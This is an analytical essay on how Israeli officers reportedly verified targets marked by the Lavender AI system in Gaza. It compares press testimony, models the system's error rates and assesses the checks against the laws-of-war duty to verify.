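| Claim | Source | People behind it | IDF's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification varied from unit to unit | Kingsley | At least eight officers | Officers always verified information from automated systems |
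| Some officers had to overhear a suspect mention his role in Hamas's armed wing | Kingsley | "Some officers" | None needed, since this fits its account |
| In some units, a listing in Lavender was enough | Kingsley | Three officers | This was not policy, and superiors would have overruled it |
| The required corroboration fell from two pieces of intelligence to one | NZ Herald | Two people | No specific reply |
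| Some soldiers in the Gaza division used no corroboration | NZ Herald | One soldier | No specific reply |
| At certain times, only the male check was required | NZ Herald | One person | No specific reply |
| The male check was the only human check on junior militants | Abraham | "Sources", including B. | An analyst must examine every target |
| The army approved Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war | Abraham | "Sources" | No specific reply |
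| Mass bombing of junior militants lasted a week or two | Abraham | E. | No specific reply |
| Officers tracked everyone on Lavender's list a few weeks later | Abraham | One source | It has no policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes |
| The male check was the only supervision for many months | +972 Magazine | Abraham, summarising his reporting | No specific reply |

The evidence best supports the view that the check varied between units. A source identified only as B., an unknown number of Abraham's other sources, and one person in the Post described checking that the target was male. Most of the claims about dates come from one person each, so any choice between them should be tentative.

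### Whether the same people spoke to all three outlets

The numbers in the table cannot be added together, because almost every source is anonymous and an officer who spoke to Abraham could have spoken to the Times or the Post a few months later. Abraham's six officers, three people in the Times and two in the Post described approval without real corroboration. That is as many as 11 people if no one was counted twice, but only six if the Times and Post sources had all spoken to Abraham.

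Two newsrooms can easily interview some of the same people, because few intelligence officers will risk prison to talk to a journalist. Suppose 500 people worked on targets, and Abraham spoke to six of them and the Times to 25. If both had picked their sources at random from all 500, they would have had about 0.3 people in common on average, and most likely none. If only 60 were willing to talk, the average would rise to 2.5. Journalists also find sources through introductions, as Abraham said he does, which makes overlap more likely.

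The Post's sources included former senior military leaders, whereas Abraham told The New Yorker that five of his six officers were "not extremely senior", so at least some of the Post's sources were different people. But the former leaders talked about audits and reports to commanders, not the male check, so they are not additional witnesses to it.

The details are more helpful. The person who told the Post about the male check also described an intermediate stage in which the work was halved, which Abraham's article does not mention. Someone repeating the published story would more likely have gone straight from the fuller checks to the male check. The soldier spoke of the Gaza division and of facial recognition, neither of which appears in Abraham's account of the check. Kingsley's three officers are harder to distinguish because his article gives only one short statement from them.

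The accounts may also depend on each other through Abraham's article, which anyone involved could have read by December 2024. Both newspapers credit +972 Magazine with the earlier report, so their journalists knew what to ask about. A question such as "Was it enough to be listed in Lavender?" can produce a yes from someone who remembers the article better than the procedure.

Abraham's claim that the Times and the Post later verified his reporting is fair as to whether the practice existed. Three newsrooms judged such testimony credible, and the Times could compare its three officers' accounts with those of more than 100 other interviewees. But neither newspaper repeated his figure of twenty seconds, and neither found that a minimal check was the general rule. The Times also found that some units demanded much more than a minimal check, which his article had not reported.

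### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The most direct later evidence comes from people who did the work, in an Associated Press investigation that the Irish Examiner published in 2025. It reported mistakes that officers had caught. In one case, the software mistook an exam list of high-school students for a list of potential militants, which could have led the IDF to misidentify about 1,000 teenagers. In another, someone discovered by chance that a machine translation had made an innocent phone call look incriminating. Officers must have looked at the underlying material in both cases, so not everyone relied on the software's conclusion. But the chance discovery of the second mistake suggests that the routine procedure would have missed it.

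In July 2025, The National's *Data-driven deaths* quoted an Israeli source who had worked in AI and intelligence-gathering. He said that Lavender "is being used a lot" but, without giving figures, called the idea that AI was killing many innocent people "fantastical". His first remark suggests that Lavender was still in use well over a year after the mass bombing of junior militants ended. Neither remark shows how carefully officers were checking the targets it marked by then.

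The IDF told The National, in the same article, that Lavender takes a defined set of sources and creates "a recommendation for who the intelligence officer should look into". This goes further than the IDF's usual description of Lavender as a database, and is closer to what the officers said. It also places the investigation after the recommendation, where the officers said it was missing. The IDF added that it had never heard of Lavender putting forward targets without human approval, which is consistent with B.'s account of giving that approval himself.

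The National presents a twenty-second review as one of its findings, but its evidence is second-hand. Nilza Amaral, of the British think tank Chatham House, said she had "heard" that operators spent about twenty seconds confirming that a target was male. The newspaper connects this with a "time constrained target", a military term for a target that forces must strike quickly. B.'s situation was different, because he was checking names on a list while the software monitored for each man's return home.

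Others seem to have made B.'s estimate sound more official as they repeated it. B. spoke of the time he would spend on each target. The London Review of Books wrote that commanders "were given" as little as twenty seconds, and The National described this as a standard procedure with an abbreviation. Ben Daniel, in his 2026 essay, writes more loosely that officers could approve targets in seconds. All three comment on the practice without adding new testimony.

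Other specialists in The National's article describe a system that does not quite match the officers' account. Chris Daniels, a former British army officer who works in machine learning, said operators might want 95 per cent confidence for a low-value target but accept 60 per cent for a high-value one. If so, a junior suspect would have needed a higher score, which would partly make up for a brief check. But Daniels was not an operator, and B. remembered attacking at a lower threshold when targets ran short.

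The article also describes Palestinians who believe that AI selected them or their relatives for strikes between December 2023 and October 2024. One, an IT technician named Ali, survived a strike on a rooftop where he was using a laptop. A friend suggested that Ali's encrypted connections had looked suspicious. The friend may be right, but neither of them could know whether Lavender had marked Ali or what an officer had checked. These cases therefore cannot show that the minimal check continued into 2024.

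The largest new body of testimony is in *NAZA*, a documentary named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. Abraham made it with Rachel Szor, who also worked with him on *No Other Land*. It premiered in Venice in September 2026, and the Guardian released it free online on 7 December, according to i24NEWS's *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA* (2026). The film uses anonymous testimony from 24 people to question how the IDF selected targets and used AI. Most of them come from Unit 8200 and other elite intelligence units, according to Refusenik's *Israeli Whistleblowers Expose the Machinery of Algorithmic Slaughter* (2026).

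The film features 24 people, four times as many as Abraham had in 2024, but it is not an independent test of his earlier work. Some of the six officers from 2024 may be among the 24, and Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026) says that the film also draws on previous investigative reporting. Abraham and Szor (2026), in *‘NAZA’*, presented the film as showing that the killing of civilians was "a calculated and intentional act". Officers who had examined each target carefully would have been less useful for that argument, though their testimony would help to show how common the minimal check was. The total of 24 also covers everyone in the film, not only those who did or saw such a check.

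The IDF disputes the film's allegations. Refusenik reports that on 13 October 2026 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu called for a criminal investigation of those involved, in a letter that described the film as defamatory and accused them of "exposing highly classified information". If the report is accurate, Netanyahu believed that at least some of the speakers had access to secrets, but he did not necessarily accept their account of how officers approved targets.

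## Which mistakes a check of the target's sex could catch

The male check could save a marked person only if it showed that the person was a woman. In units where officers checked nothing else, its value depended on how often Lavender was wrong and how many of the people it wrongly marked were women. The IDF had an estimate of Lavender's error rate. No source gives the number of women, but the officers' descriptions of typical mistakes suggest that it was small.

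### The sample of several hundred names

The estimate comes from a sample checked by hand before the sweeping approval of Lavender's lists. Abraham's sources said that the sample was random and that Lavender had correctly identified people's affiliation with Hamas in 90 per cent of cases.

This is a measure of precision, the share of marked people who really are militants. "90 per cent accurate" can also mean that software classifies nine in ten people correctly, whether or not they belong to the group it is meant to find. If that group is small, most of the people the software marks can still be wrongly marked. Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018) give an example about guessing people's sexual orientation. If 4 per cent of people are gay, and a classifier is right nine times in ten about gay and straight people alike, nearly three-quarters of those it labels gay are straight.

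Militants are an even smaller share of Gaza's population. In August 2025, +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* reported that a classified IDF database listed 47,653 people as active in the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, or about 2 per cent of residents. Software that classified 90 per cent of militants and 90 per cent of civilians correctly would have marked roughly 270,000 people, about five in six of them civilians. Lavender marked 37,000 at its peak, so its 90 per cent figure cannot refer to that kind of accuracy. If 90 per cent of the people it marked really were militants, it wrongly marked only about one in 600 of the other residents. That is quite selective, but it still amounts to thousands of people in a population of 2.3 million.

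A sample of 300 names would have a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points at the 95 per cent confidence level, so the true figure would probably be between 87 and 93 per cent. With 900 names, the margin would be about two points. Several hundred names are therefore enough for a decent estimate, but the margin accounts only for chance in drawing the sample, not for mistakes by the people who checked it.

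The 10 per cent error rate includes only the mistakes that the staff noticed. Any they missed were counted in the 90 per cent judged correct. No source says what evidence the staff used, but if they reread the intercepts and phone records that Lavender had processed, they may have repeated its errors. For example, a man with the same name as a militant would look guilty to anyone who opened the militant's file.

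It is also unclear what the staff counted as correct. Abraham writes in one place that the test measured affiliation with Hamas, and in another that 10 per cent of the targets were not members of its military wing. Hamas also governed Gaza, so a ministry clerk who was never a fighter might count as affiliated.

### Lower thresholds and loose labels

The sample covers Lavender's list at one threshold. By B.'s account, officers lowered it on some days to find more targets, so they were attacking people who resembled known militants less closely. Suppose, for illustration, that 20,000 people score above the original threshold and 90 per cent of them are militants. Lowering it adds another 10,000 people, of whom 70 per cent are militants. Precision across the whole list falls to about 83 per cent. But if officers have already gone through the original names, everyone they attack that day comes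 from the added group, and 30 per cent of that group are not militants.

Pressure for more targets also came from the top. Ben Daniel recounts an exchange from about 48 hours into the war, which the Israeli newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth first published. Herzi Halevi, then the IDF's chief of staff, told the cabinet that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, and Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000. When Halevi answered that the army did not have that many approved targets, Netanyahu said, "I don't care about targets." The exchange helps to explain why officers who had run out of names did not stop, though it does not show who lowered the threshold.

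Because 37,000 was the peak, the staff may have drawn their sample from a shorter, stricter list. In that case, an error rate of 10 per cent is too low for the full 37,000. Precision may also have fallen as more people moved and changed phones, or risen if engineers used the mistakes in the sample to correct the software. No source gives a later figure.

The training data affected both whom Lavender marked and what counted as a correct mark. A source who had worked with the data science team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the team's examples of Hamas operatives included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. He did not consider the ministry's employees militants, and it "bothered" him that the team used the term "Hamas operative" so loosely.

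He argued that this was a problem even if one thought these people deserved to die. They have civilian jobs and their phone habits reflect that, so software that learns from their data will look for similar habits in the rest of the population. An ambulance driver, for example, might call many of the same numbers as a civil defence worker and get a high score despite having no connection to Hamas.

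Loose labels could also have inflated the 90 per cent figure. If the staff who checked the sample used the same broad definition, they would have counted a marked civil defence worker as correct. Suppose that 100 of the 900 correct marks in a batch of 1,000 were such workers. B. thought that civil defence personnel and police "don't really endanger soldiers", so precision by his standard would be 80 per cent. Some ministry employees may also have fought for Hamas's armed wing, so nobody could determine the right figure without checking each person.

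Emelie Andersin, a doctoral researcher at Leiden University, argues in *Israel's Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, a Lieber Institute article on military decision-support software, that overly broad categories inevitably produce systematic errors. Human Rights Watch says the IDF has banned Palestinian human rights organisations in the West Bank as "terrorist groups". It warns that similarly broad definitions in Lavender's training data would bias its scores, but does not claim to know that the IDF used them. The specific examples in Abraham's article are stronger evidence, although the one about training data comes from a single source.

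### What the check would remove

In a hypothetical example, Lavender marks 1,000 people and is wrong about 100 of them, the error rate the sample suggests. Twenty of the 100 are women. An officer hears their voices and rejects all 20, which leaves 980 people, including 80 men who are not militants. The share of targets who are militants rises from 90 to about 92 per cent.

The result depends on the number of women, as the table shows.

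| Women among the 100 mistakes | Wrongly marked men who remain | Precision after the male check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90% |
| 20 | 80 | 92% |
| 50 | 50 | 95% |
| 80 | 20 | 98% |

If Lavender's mistakes were spread evenly between the sexes, the check would catch half of them. The real share was probably lower, because software trained on a group with almost no women is likely to give women low scores, and most people's names would already have revealed their sex. The voice check therefore makes most sense as a test of who was using a phone.

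B. blamed most of Lavender's mistakes on phones that men had borrowed. But he was talking about people whom the IDF went on to bomb, so he would have left out any women whom the check had already saved. His remark therefore doesn't show what share of the original mistakes the check removed. He did think that many got past it, since he said that they "happened often".

Other sources described further types of mistake. The last column of the table suggests what else an officer could have looked at.

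| Reported mistake | Would the male check catch it? | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A militant's wife now has his phone | Usually | The male check itself |
| His son, brother or another man has it | No | Earlier recordings of the militant's voice |
| A resident has the same name and nickname as a militant | Almost never, because they are nearly always the same sex | Age, address or identity number |
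| A police officer or civil defence worker communicates like a militant | Only if the worker is a woman | The person's job |
| A militant's relative communicates like him | Only if the relative is a woman | The content of the calls |
| A man has left Hamas | No | Evidence of what he has done recently |
| The marked person is a minor | Only by accident, if a boy's voice sounds like a woman's | Date of birth |

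The phone cases involve two different mistakes. Lavender may give someone a high score because he uses a device that once belonged to a militant, which puts the wrong person on the list. Or it may correctly mark a militant while his brother is carrying his phone, so the bomb hits the wrong house. Staff who checked only whether a person was affiliated with Hamas would have counted the second case as correct, so deaths from such mistakes could come on top of the 10 per cent. B. did not say which of the two mistakes he meant.

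Checking that a target was male would not have alerted an officer to the target's age. One source told Abraham that Lavender marked some minors, and that operatives were normally over 17 but "that was not a condition". A 16-year-old can be a fighter, so a young age does not prove that the mark was wrong, but it is a reason to look more closely.

The check would work best on mistakes that affect men and women equally, such as when Israeli software mistook an exam list of roughly 1,000 students for a list of potential militants. If half the students were girls, checking that each target was male would have cleared about 500 people and left 500 teenage boys on the list.

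Twenty seconds is enough to tell whether a voice is male, so listening for a minute to answer the same question would catch few additional mistakes. The checks also took up only a small part of B.'s shift, since 50 would take about 17 minutes and 100 about 33. If his other duties had left him the time, he could have spent three minutes on each of 50 names in two and a half hours.

The IDF had already used a better check on the several hundred names in the sample, which by definition could detect the mistakes that make up the 10 per cent. Doing it for everyone would have taken far longer, though no source says how long the staff spent on each name. One of Abraham's sources said that there was no "zero-error" policy and that the army treated mistakes statistically. The army could estimate from the sample how many people were wrongly marked, but officers still had to examine the others individually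 to find out which.

### Why 3,700 is not a death toll

Ten per cent of 37,000 is 3,700 people. The margin of error for a sample of 300 makes the range about 2,400 to 5,000. Andersin infers from the same error rate that the system may have misidentified thousands of civilians, which is reasonable as an estimate of how many people were wrongly marked.

The number of people the IDF killed by mistake could be lower or higher than 3,700. It could be lower because the IDF did not attack everyone on the list, some strikes missed the person they were meant for, and officers would have rejected some of the wrongly marked people because they were women. It could be higher because the list kept changing, so Lavender may have marked more than 37,000 different people over the course of the war. A strike on a wrongly marked man at home could also kill his whole family. A., one of the officers, gave the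 example of a house with one Hamas member and ten civilians. If the IDF struck 100 such houses, the supposed Hamas member in each was actually a civilian, and everyone inside died, the strikes would kill 1,100 civilians.

The classified database gives some idea of how many targets the IDF reached. By May 2025, after 19 months of war, the IDF believed it had killed about 8,900 of the 47,653 people listed, or 19 per cent, according to +972 Magazine. It considered 7,330 of these deaths certain and the rest probable. The great majority of the dead were junior, and the total presumably includes fighters who died in ground combat. Nineteen per cent of 3,700 would be about 700 people.

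Even that is only a rough guide. No source says that this database and Lavender contain the same people, and the IDF may have killed wrongly marked civilians at a higher or lower rate than real militants. Intelligence sources also said that the database leaves out militants whom the IDF killed but could not identify by name. The IDF did not dispute the figures at first, but three weeks later it told the Guardian that they were incorrect.

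Ben Daniel writes that "accuracy is not the same as restraint". A longer list can contain more mistakes even if a smaller share of its names are wrong. Before the war, the IDF had a few dozen human targets. If half the names on a list of 50 had been wrong, there would have been 25 mistakes. At 90 per cent precision, a list of 37,000 has 3,700.

### Whether a later step could have caught a wrong identification

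Once a marked target had passed the check that he was male, the next step was to estimate the harm to civilians around him. That estimate counted every marked man as a militant, so a man marked by mistake was included in the strike's military gain when he should have been counted among the civilians. Abraham's sources said the calculation was so automatic that it sometimes produced figures that were not whole numbers.

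A more careful version of this step could have exposed a mistake. Three officers told Kingsley that they or their colleagues sometimes hacked a target's phone and listened to the conversations near it to learn who was with him. In some cases they could tell how many floors he had climbed. Someone who listened to a man at home for an evening might realise that he was a policeman, or that the phone had changed hands. But seven officials and soldiers said that officers often lacked the time or resources for this, particularly when tracking low-ranking militants early in the war. So the people who had passed the weakest identity check were also the least likely to be monitored this way.

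In November and December 2023, air force analysts urged colleagues to use more drone surveillance to look for civilians. Internal assessments recorded little or no action on this advice for at least several weeks. Drones would have helped officers count the people in and around a house, but would rarely have shown whether the target was a militant.

The tracking step may have made precision worse. A civilian who comes home every evening triggers an alert from Where's Daddy? as easily as a militant does, and may do so more often. One of Abraham's sources said that a target might leave his house at night to sleep "underground". The reservist David remembered militants throwing away their phones, and those militants would rarely have triggered an alert.

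Suppose that, in the earlier example, the software finds 30 per cent of the 900 militants at home but 80 per cent of the 80 wrongly marked men. It would send alerts for 270 militants and 64 civilians. Precision among the people the IDF could now bomb would be about 81 per cent, down from 92 per cent after the male check. These percentages are invented, and no source has measured the effect. The effect would be smaller if many militants kept going home with their phones, as some evidently did.

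The location could also be out of date by the time the bomb fell. Eight officers told Kingsley that hours often passed between the assessment of civilian risk and the strike. In mid-November 2023 the air force tried to kill a money changer connected to Palestinian Islamic Jihad seven hours after intelligence officers had last checked where he was and who was with him. The strike killed two women, and the money changer survived because he had left.

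One of Abraham's sources said that he had "many times" attacked a house when the target was not at home. Officers sometimes checked the location again, but at other times they went ahead, reasoning that the man had been there in the last few hours. Another check just before the strike could have prevented some of the deaths in these attacks. It would not have saved a wrongly marked man who was at home, because it would have confirmed that he was there.

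The last opportunity to discover a mistake came after the strike. In earlier wars, intelligence staff had listened to the phone calls of bereaved relatives, who might say something that showed the man was not a militant. By checking a few hundred strikes this way, the IDF could have learned whether Lavender's precision was holding up, especially on days when officers used a lower threshold. If the IDF dropped this procedure for junior militants, as the officers said, it had no routine way to notice a fall in precision since the sample.

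The IDF's comments on its classified database seem to conflict with the officers' account. The IDF told the Guardian that it counts dead militants by using bomb damage assessment methods, which check the results of a strike, and by comparing various sources. A person familiar with the database said that the IDF had a specific piece of intelligence for each death it considered certain. Since most of those dead were junior, the IDF must have confirmed many junior deaths eventually. The two accounts can both be true if analysts confirmed these deaths later, from other intelligence, and not routinely after each strike.

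The IDF's earlier public totals are much weaker evidence. An official security source told +972 Magazine that at the start of the war the army relied on commanders' reports of how many "terrorists" they had killed. An intelligence source who accompanied troops said that people "are promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death". These totals cannot confirm that Lavender chose the right people, because they may include civilians whom the army recorded as militants.

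The classified database may allow a better test than the original sample. According to the sources, its 47,653 names come from internal Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad documents that the army acquired. The IDF could check how many of the people Lavender marked appear in those documents. The journalists could not do this because they obtained only the totals. They were also unable to verify the documents. A missing name would not prove that someone was a civilian, because the groups' records may be incomplete. But if far fewer than 90 per cent of the marked people appeared in them, the IDF would have reason to doubt the sample. No source says whether the IDF has made this comparison.

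## Whether so short a check meets the legal duty to verify

A check can miss most of Lavender's mistakes and still be lawful. The laws of war do not prohibit every mistaken killing of civilians, but they require attackers to make a real effort to find out whom they are attacking. If officers established only that a junior suspect was a man before the IDF bombed his home, they very probably broke that rule. A quick check that included one genuine piece of corroborating evidence is much easier to defend.

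### The duty to verify and the presumption of civilian status

The main rule is Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and not a civilian. A person is a lawful target only if he is a combatant, belongs to an organised armed group or is taking a direct part in the fighting. Under Article 50(1), attackers who doubt whether someone is a civilian must treat him as one.

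Israel is not a party to the Protocol, but customary law, which comes from the general practice of states, binds countries whether or not they have joined a treaty. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, concludes that the duty to verify is probably customary, both in wars between states and in wars against armed groups. If so, the duty applies whichever kind of war Israel is fighting in Gaza. Neuman (2021), in *Considering the Principle of Precautions*, uses the Protocol's wording as his reference point for the customary duties. He used to head the IDF's International Law Department but was speaking in a personal capacity.

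The customary status of the presumption is less settled, and states disagree about how much doubt triggers it. But Israel's Supreme Court has set a similar standard. In *Public Committee Against Torture v. Government* (*HCJ 769/02*), a 2006 ruling on Israel's targeted killings, Judges Barak, Rivlin and Beinisch held that such killings are neither always lawful nor always unlawful. The ruling requires "well based, strong and convincing information" before the army treats a civilian as someone it may attack. The army bears a heavy burden of proof and must verify carefully when there is doubt. In an extract published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Court also treats the customary parts of the Fourth Geneva Convention as Israeli law. By the same reasoning, an Israeli court could apply a customary duty to verify.

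The IDF could object that the Court was writing about individually chosen suspects in a less intense conflict, and about civilians who join in the fighting rather than members of an army-like group. This objection has some force when the IDF knows that a man is a Hamas fighter, but much less when he may not belong to Hamas.

### What "feasible" means

Lawyers usually take "feasible" to mean practicable or practically possible, considering both humanitarian and military needs. Wolf reads this as requiring an army to take a precaution if the benefit to civilians outweighs the military drawbacks, which may include slower operations, greater danger to its own troops or real militants escaping. This test is separate from proportionality, which compares the civilian harm expected from a strike with the military advantage. These drawbacks are not always an excuse, though. Saving time can never justify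 deliberately attacking a civilian, and a method that marks civilians extremely often may be indiscriminate if nobody corrects it.

Another check is more useful when more mistakes remain. In Wolf's example, halving the errors is worth far more when 20% of marks are wrong than when 1% are. Lavender's reported error rate of 10% is closer to the first case.

The earlier example of 1,000 marked people shows how the comparison might work. After the male check, 980 remained, and 80 of them were not militants. Suppose that spending three minutes on each file would expose half of those mistakes. The work would take 49 hours and save 40 men from being wrongly targeted, or about 75 minutes for each man, not counting the people who lived with him. If an hour on each file exposed four mistakes in five, the time would rise to about 15 hours for each man. These detection rates are invented, and either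 check would also reject some real militants. Even so, an army with hundreds of people working on targets would struggle to show that the three-minute check was infeasible. The feasibility of the hour-long check is more debatable, especially just before a ground invasion.

Courts judge a commander by what was reasonable at the time of the strike, not by its outcome. Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, quotes a judgment in which the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position would have expected. That case was about proportionality, but lawyers apply a similar standard to verification by asking whether the attacker had reasonable grounds to believe the target was lawful.

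The legal standard is loose. Andersin cites a 2020 experiment in which military officers and legal experts could not agree on the maximum acceptable loss of civilian life. She also points out that the law does not specify how much a commander must know about his software's error rates. This gap matters less for Lavender because, by the officers' account, the IDF had measured Lavender's error rate before approving the lists, so a commander who knew the result could not plead ignorance.

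### The case that a brief check can be lawful

No rule sets a minimum time for verifying a target. Michael Schmitt of West Point makes the fullest legal argument in the IDF's favour in *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Articles of War, Lieber Institute, 2024). He thinks critics have isolated the twenty seconds from a longer series of steps. A fair judgement would also have to consider how Lavender produced its output and what other people did before the strike.

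Schmitt argues that how much checking is reasonable depends on the target and the pace of the battle. An analyst can verify a rocket launcher very quickly. Software can also bring together information that a person would miss, so a short review may be better informed than a long search through separate archives. He thinks that in some circumstances an army would arguably break its duty to take precautions if it had such tools and didn't use them.

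Wolf's analysis also supports this, although he uses Lavender only as an illustration and does not assume the press reports are accurate. He argues that the duty to verify applies at every stage, from deciding which groups are lawful targets to locating a particular person. Work done before B. saw a name should therefore count. One of the first precautions Wolf suggests is to measure how often the software wrongly marks civilians. The IDF's staff did this, at least roughly, when they checked several hundred names by hand. Wolf also treats checking that the target is male as a possible precaution, because it adds a fact the software may not have used.

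In its defence, the IDF could argue that it tested Lavender, found nine in ten of its marks correct, added a quick check for one kind of mistake and saved its scarce analysts for senior commanders. It could say that, in an emergency, these steps gave officers reasonable grounds to believe that each marked man was a militant.

Schmitt does not go that far. He relies heavily on the IDF's description of Lavender as a database that makes no predictions, and he assumes that a more senior analyst reviews the conclusions. He writes that a suspected fighter who is not in a firefight demands "far greater effort" than a rocket launcher, and he finds reports that some analysts accepted whatever the systems produced "especially troubling". He is therefore defending a brief check as one step in a fuller process. He says he has no first-hand knowledge of how the IDF uses the systems and is assessing them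 in the abstract.

### The case that the male check is not enough

Being 90 per cent sure that a target is a militant may be enough to overcome the presumption of civilian status. Intelligence is never certain, and an army that had to remove all doubt could hardly fight a group whose members wear no uniform. But the duty to verify also requires officers to carry out any other feasible check that would expose more mistakes, even when they already believe that the target is probably a militant. The sample's result does not excuse them from this, because the IDF knew from it that thousands of people on the list might not be militants. Listening for a man's voice could not identify most of those people.

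Better checks existed. Some units waited until they heard a suspect mention his role in Hamas's armed wing, and the staff who tested the sample must have looked at more than a person's sex. The IDF may not have had enough information to check everyone this way, but B. did not describe looking for such information.

Officers often had time for a longer check, because a marked man was not usually about to fire at anyone when the IDF bombed him at home, and hours could pass before he got there. Elliott, writing on the international law blog Opinio Juris, argues that the IDF should have handled most targets in the first days as planned strikes, which allow fuller checks, rather than as sudden opportunities. No Israeli ground troops were in Gaza on 8 October, so he considers rockets the main threat to Israeli forces then. His argument is weaker for the period after the invasion began on 27 October,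 when militants could attack soldiers in the streets. Even then, an officer had no obvious reason to decide within seconds about a man who was not home yet.

If Elliott is right that the IDF described how the process was designed and the officers described how it was carried out, the IDF's written procedure could be lawful even if many of the strikes were not. He says that killing someone solely on the output of a crude model would be "reckless and undeniably criminal".

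Elliott's calculation about lawyers is less persuasive. The IDF announced 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, and he estimates that about ten lawyers were on duty to review them. He thinks they could not have done this diligently, but his figures give each lawyer almost 17 minutes per target. That may be enough to read a well-prepared file, though not to investigate a new suspect. Cox, a former military lawyer, replied to Elliott's article that the law does not require a lawyer to review every target, because trained commanders can apply the rules themselves.

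Andersin takes the firmest position, writing in her Lieber Institute article that so superficial a check "cannot, under any circumstances" satisfy the principle of distinction, the rule that armies may attack only military targets. She is right if the only verification was checking that the target was male, but she goes too far if an analyst had already established that the man was a militant and an officer was only confirming who had his phone. In her longer academic article, she is more careful, saying that such a review would raise "serious" legal concerns but that it remains unclear how much time the law requires.

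Human Rights Watch concludes that if Israeli forces acted on the tools' output without sufficient scrutiny or additional information, and civilians were harmed, they violated the laws of war and may have committed war crimes. The organisation also objects that a suspicion score reverses the presumption of civilian status, because the software treats ordinary behaviour as a reason to regard someone as a target. A score has that effect if officers must accept it unless they hear a woman's voice, but it need not if analysts only use it to decide whom to investigate. Human Rights Watch could not document when the IDF used the tools or what other intelligence it combined with them.

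Choices made before the check, such as where to set the threshold, could also break the duty. Wolf describes raising the threshold as a possible precaution, since the software would then mark fewer civilians, though it would also miss more militants. B. says officers lowered it on days when targets ran short. An army may accept more errors to stop a dangerous enemy, but wanting more names is a poor reason to do so unless the extra strikes bring a real military benefit.

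The duty also covers finding the right place. Wolf mentions NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during the Kosovo war, when the attackers mistook it for another building. By the same logic, correctly identifying a militant would not be enough if officers bombed his brother's house because his brother had the phone.

### Three versions of the facts

The legal result depends on which account of the check is accurate. The table applies to a strike on a junior suspect who is at home and poses no immediate threat.

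| What officers did | Best argument that it was lawful | Best argument that it was not | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the male check | A test had found nine marks in ten correct | Officers skipped feasible checks that could have exposed many of the remaining mistakes | Very probably unlawful |
| Found one corroborating item | The emergency made a second source impractical | The item repeated evidence that Lavender had already used, or a second source was easy to get | Lawful in some cases |
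| A full independent examination | An analyst assessed the evidence against each person | The analyst approved the name without really assessing it | Lawful, if the examination was genuine |

Checking that the target is male might be enough as a last step, such as when a known militant's phone could have changed hands. The check might also matter less if soldiers could see the man firing at them, because his conduct would make him a target whether or not Lavender had marked him. Neither situation resembles the one B. described.

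The middle version is the hardest to judge. The quality of the item matters more than the time an officer spent on it. A recorded call in which a man discusses his duties in Hamas's armed wing could be convincing on its own, and an officer might understand it in less than a minute. Learning that he shared a WhatsApp group with a militant would add nothing if Lavender had already counted it. A rule that was reasonable on 8 October could become unlawful weeks later, once the IDF had time to do more.

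A full examination would satisfy the duty to verify, even if the analyst made an honest mistake. But for the strike to be lawful, the IDF would still have to show that the expected civilian deaths were not excessive, which could be difficult if officers risked 20 civilians to kill one junior militant.

The duty also continues after approval. Henckaerts's *Study on customary international humanitarian law* lists a customary rule that forces must, as far as they can, call off or pause a strike once it is clear that the target is not military. An officer who listened to a man at home and realised that he was a civilian would have to try to stop the strike, even if the target had passed every earlier check.

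### Who is responsible

Israel would be responsible for unlawful strikes even if the officers had broken the IDF's own rules, because a state answers for members of its armed forces who exceed their authority, as Schmitt points out in his Articles of War article. The IDF's statement that relying on Lavender alone was never its policy may therefore protect senior commanders, but it would not protect the state. Schmitt adds that the IDF must watch for possible abuse of the systems.

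Within the army, the duty to verify falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". This clearly includes the commander who orders the strike, and probably also the people who design the procedure for choosing targets, because their decisions determine what the commander knows. Wolf quotes a committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the international tribunal's prosecutor. The committee wrote that a commander must set up "an effective intelligence gathering system" to collect and evaluate information about targets, and must direct his forces to use the available technical means to identify targets properly.

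If Abraham's sources are right, the commanders who approved Lavender's lists bear more responsibility than B. They could see the results of the sample, assign more analysts or require another check. B. could not change the procedure, and his superiors had told him he could rely on the machine. But some junior officers reportedly checked more, so B. may have had a choice as well. Andersin says military commanders are primarily responsible for taking precautions, but she leaves open how much responsibility the analysts bear.

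Criminal guilt is harder to establish than a breach of the duty to verify. A prosecutor would normally have to prove that someone intentionally attacked civilians, and lawyers disagree about whether knowingly accepting the risk is enough. An officer could honestly say that he thought any one man on Lavender's list was a militant, but not that he thought everyone he approved in a day was one. If each mark had a 90 per cent chance of being right, an officer who approved 50 names had a more than 99 per cent chance of approving at least one person who was not a militant. The commanders who approved the entire list could be practically certain that it included civilians, though they would not know which ones.

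That knowledge alone does not prove a crime, because every method of choosing targets produces some mistakes. In her Lieber Institute article, Andersin argues that continuing to use a flawed system without safeguards is unlawful if civilian deaths are foreseeable. Civilian deaths are foreseeable in almost any bombing campaign, so the stronger part of her argument is the lack of safeguards. A commander who knew the error rate and had a feasible way to reduce it, but chose not to, would be in a much worse legal position than one who had tried.

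Cox is right that a court could not responsibly convict anyone on the word of unnamed officers quoted in the press. Prosecutors would need witnesses they could question, or the IDF's own records.

### Investigations and access to records

Israel's Supreme Court ruled in 2006 that the military must examine each targeted killing beforehand, and that an independent investigation must examine it afterwards, subject to the Court's review. The officers said the IDF stopped checking whom it had killed in strikes on junior militants. If so, investigating those strikes afterwards would have been very difficult.

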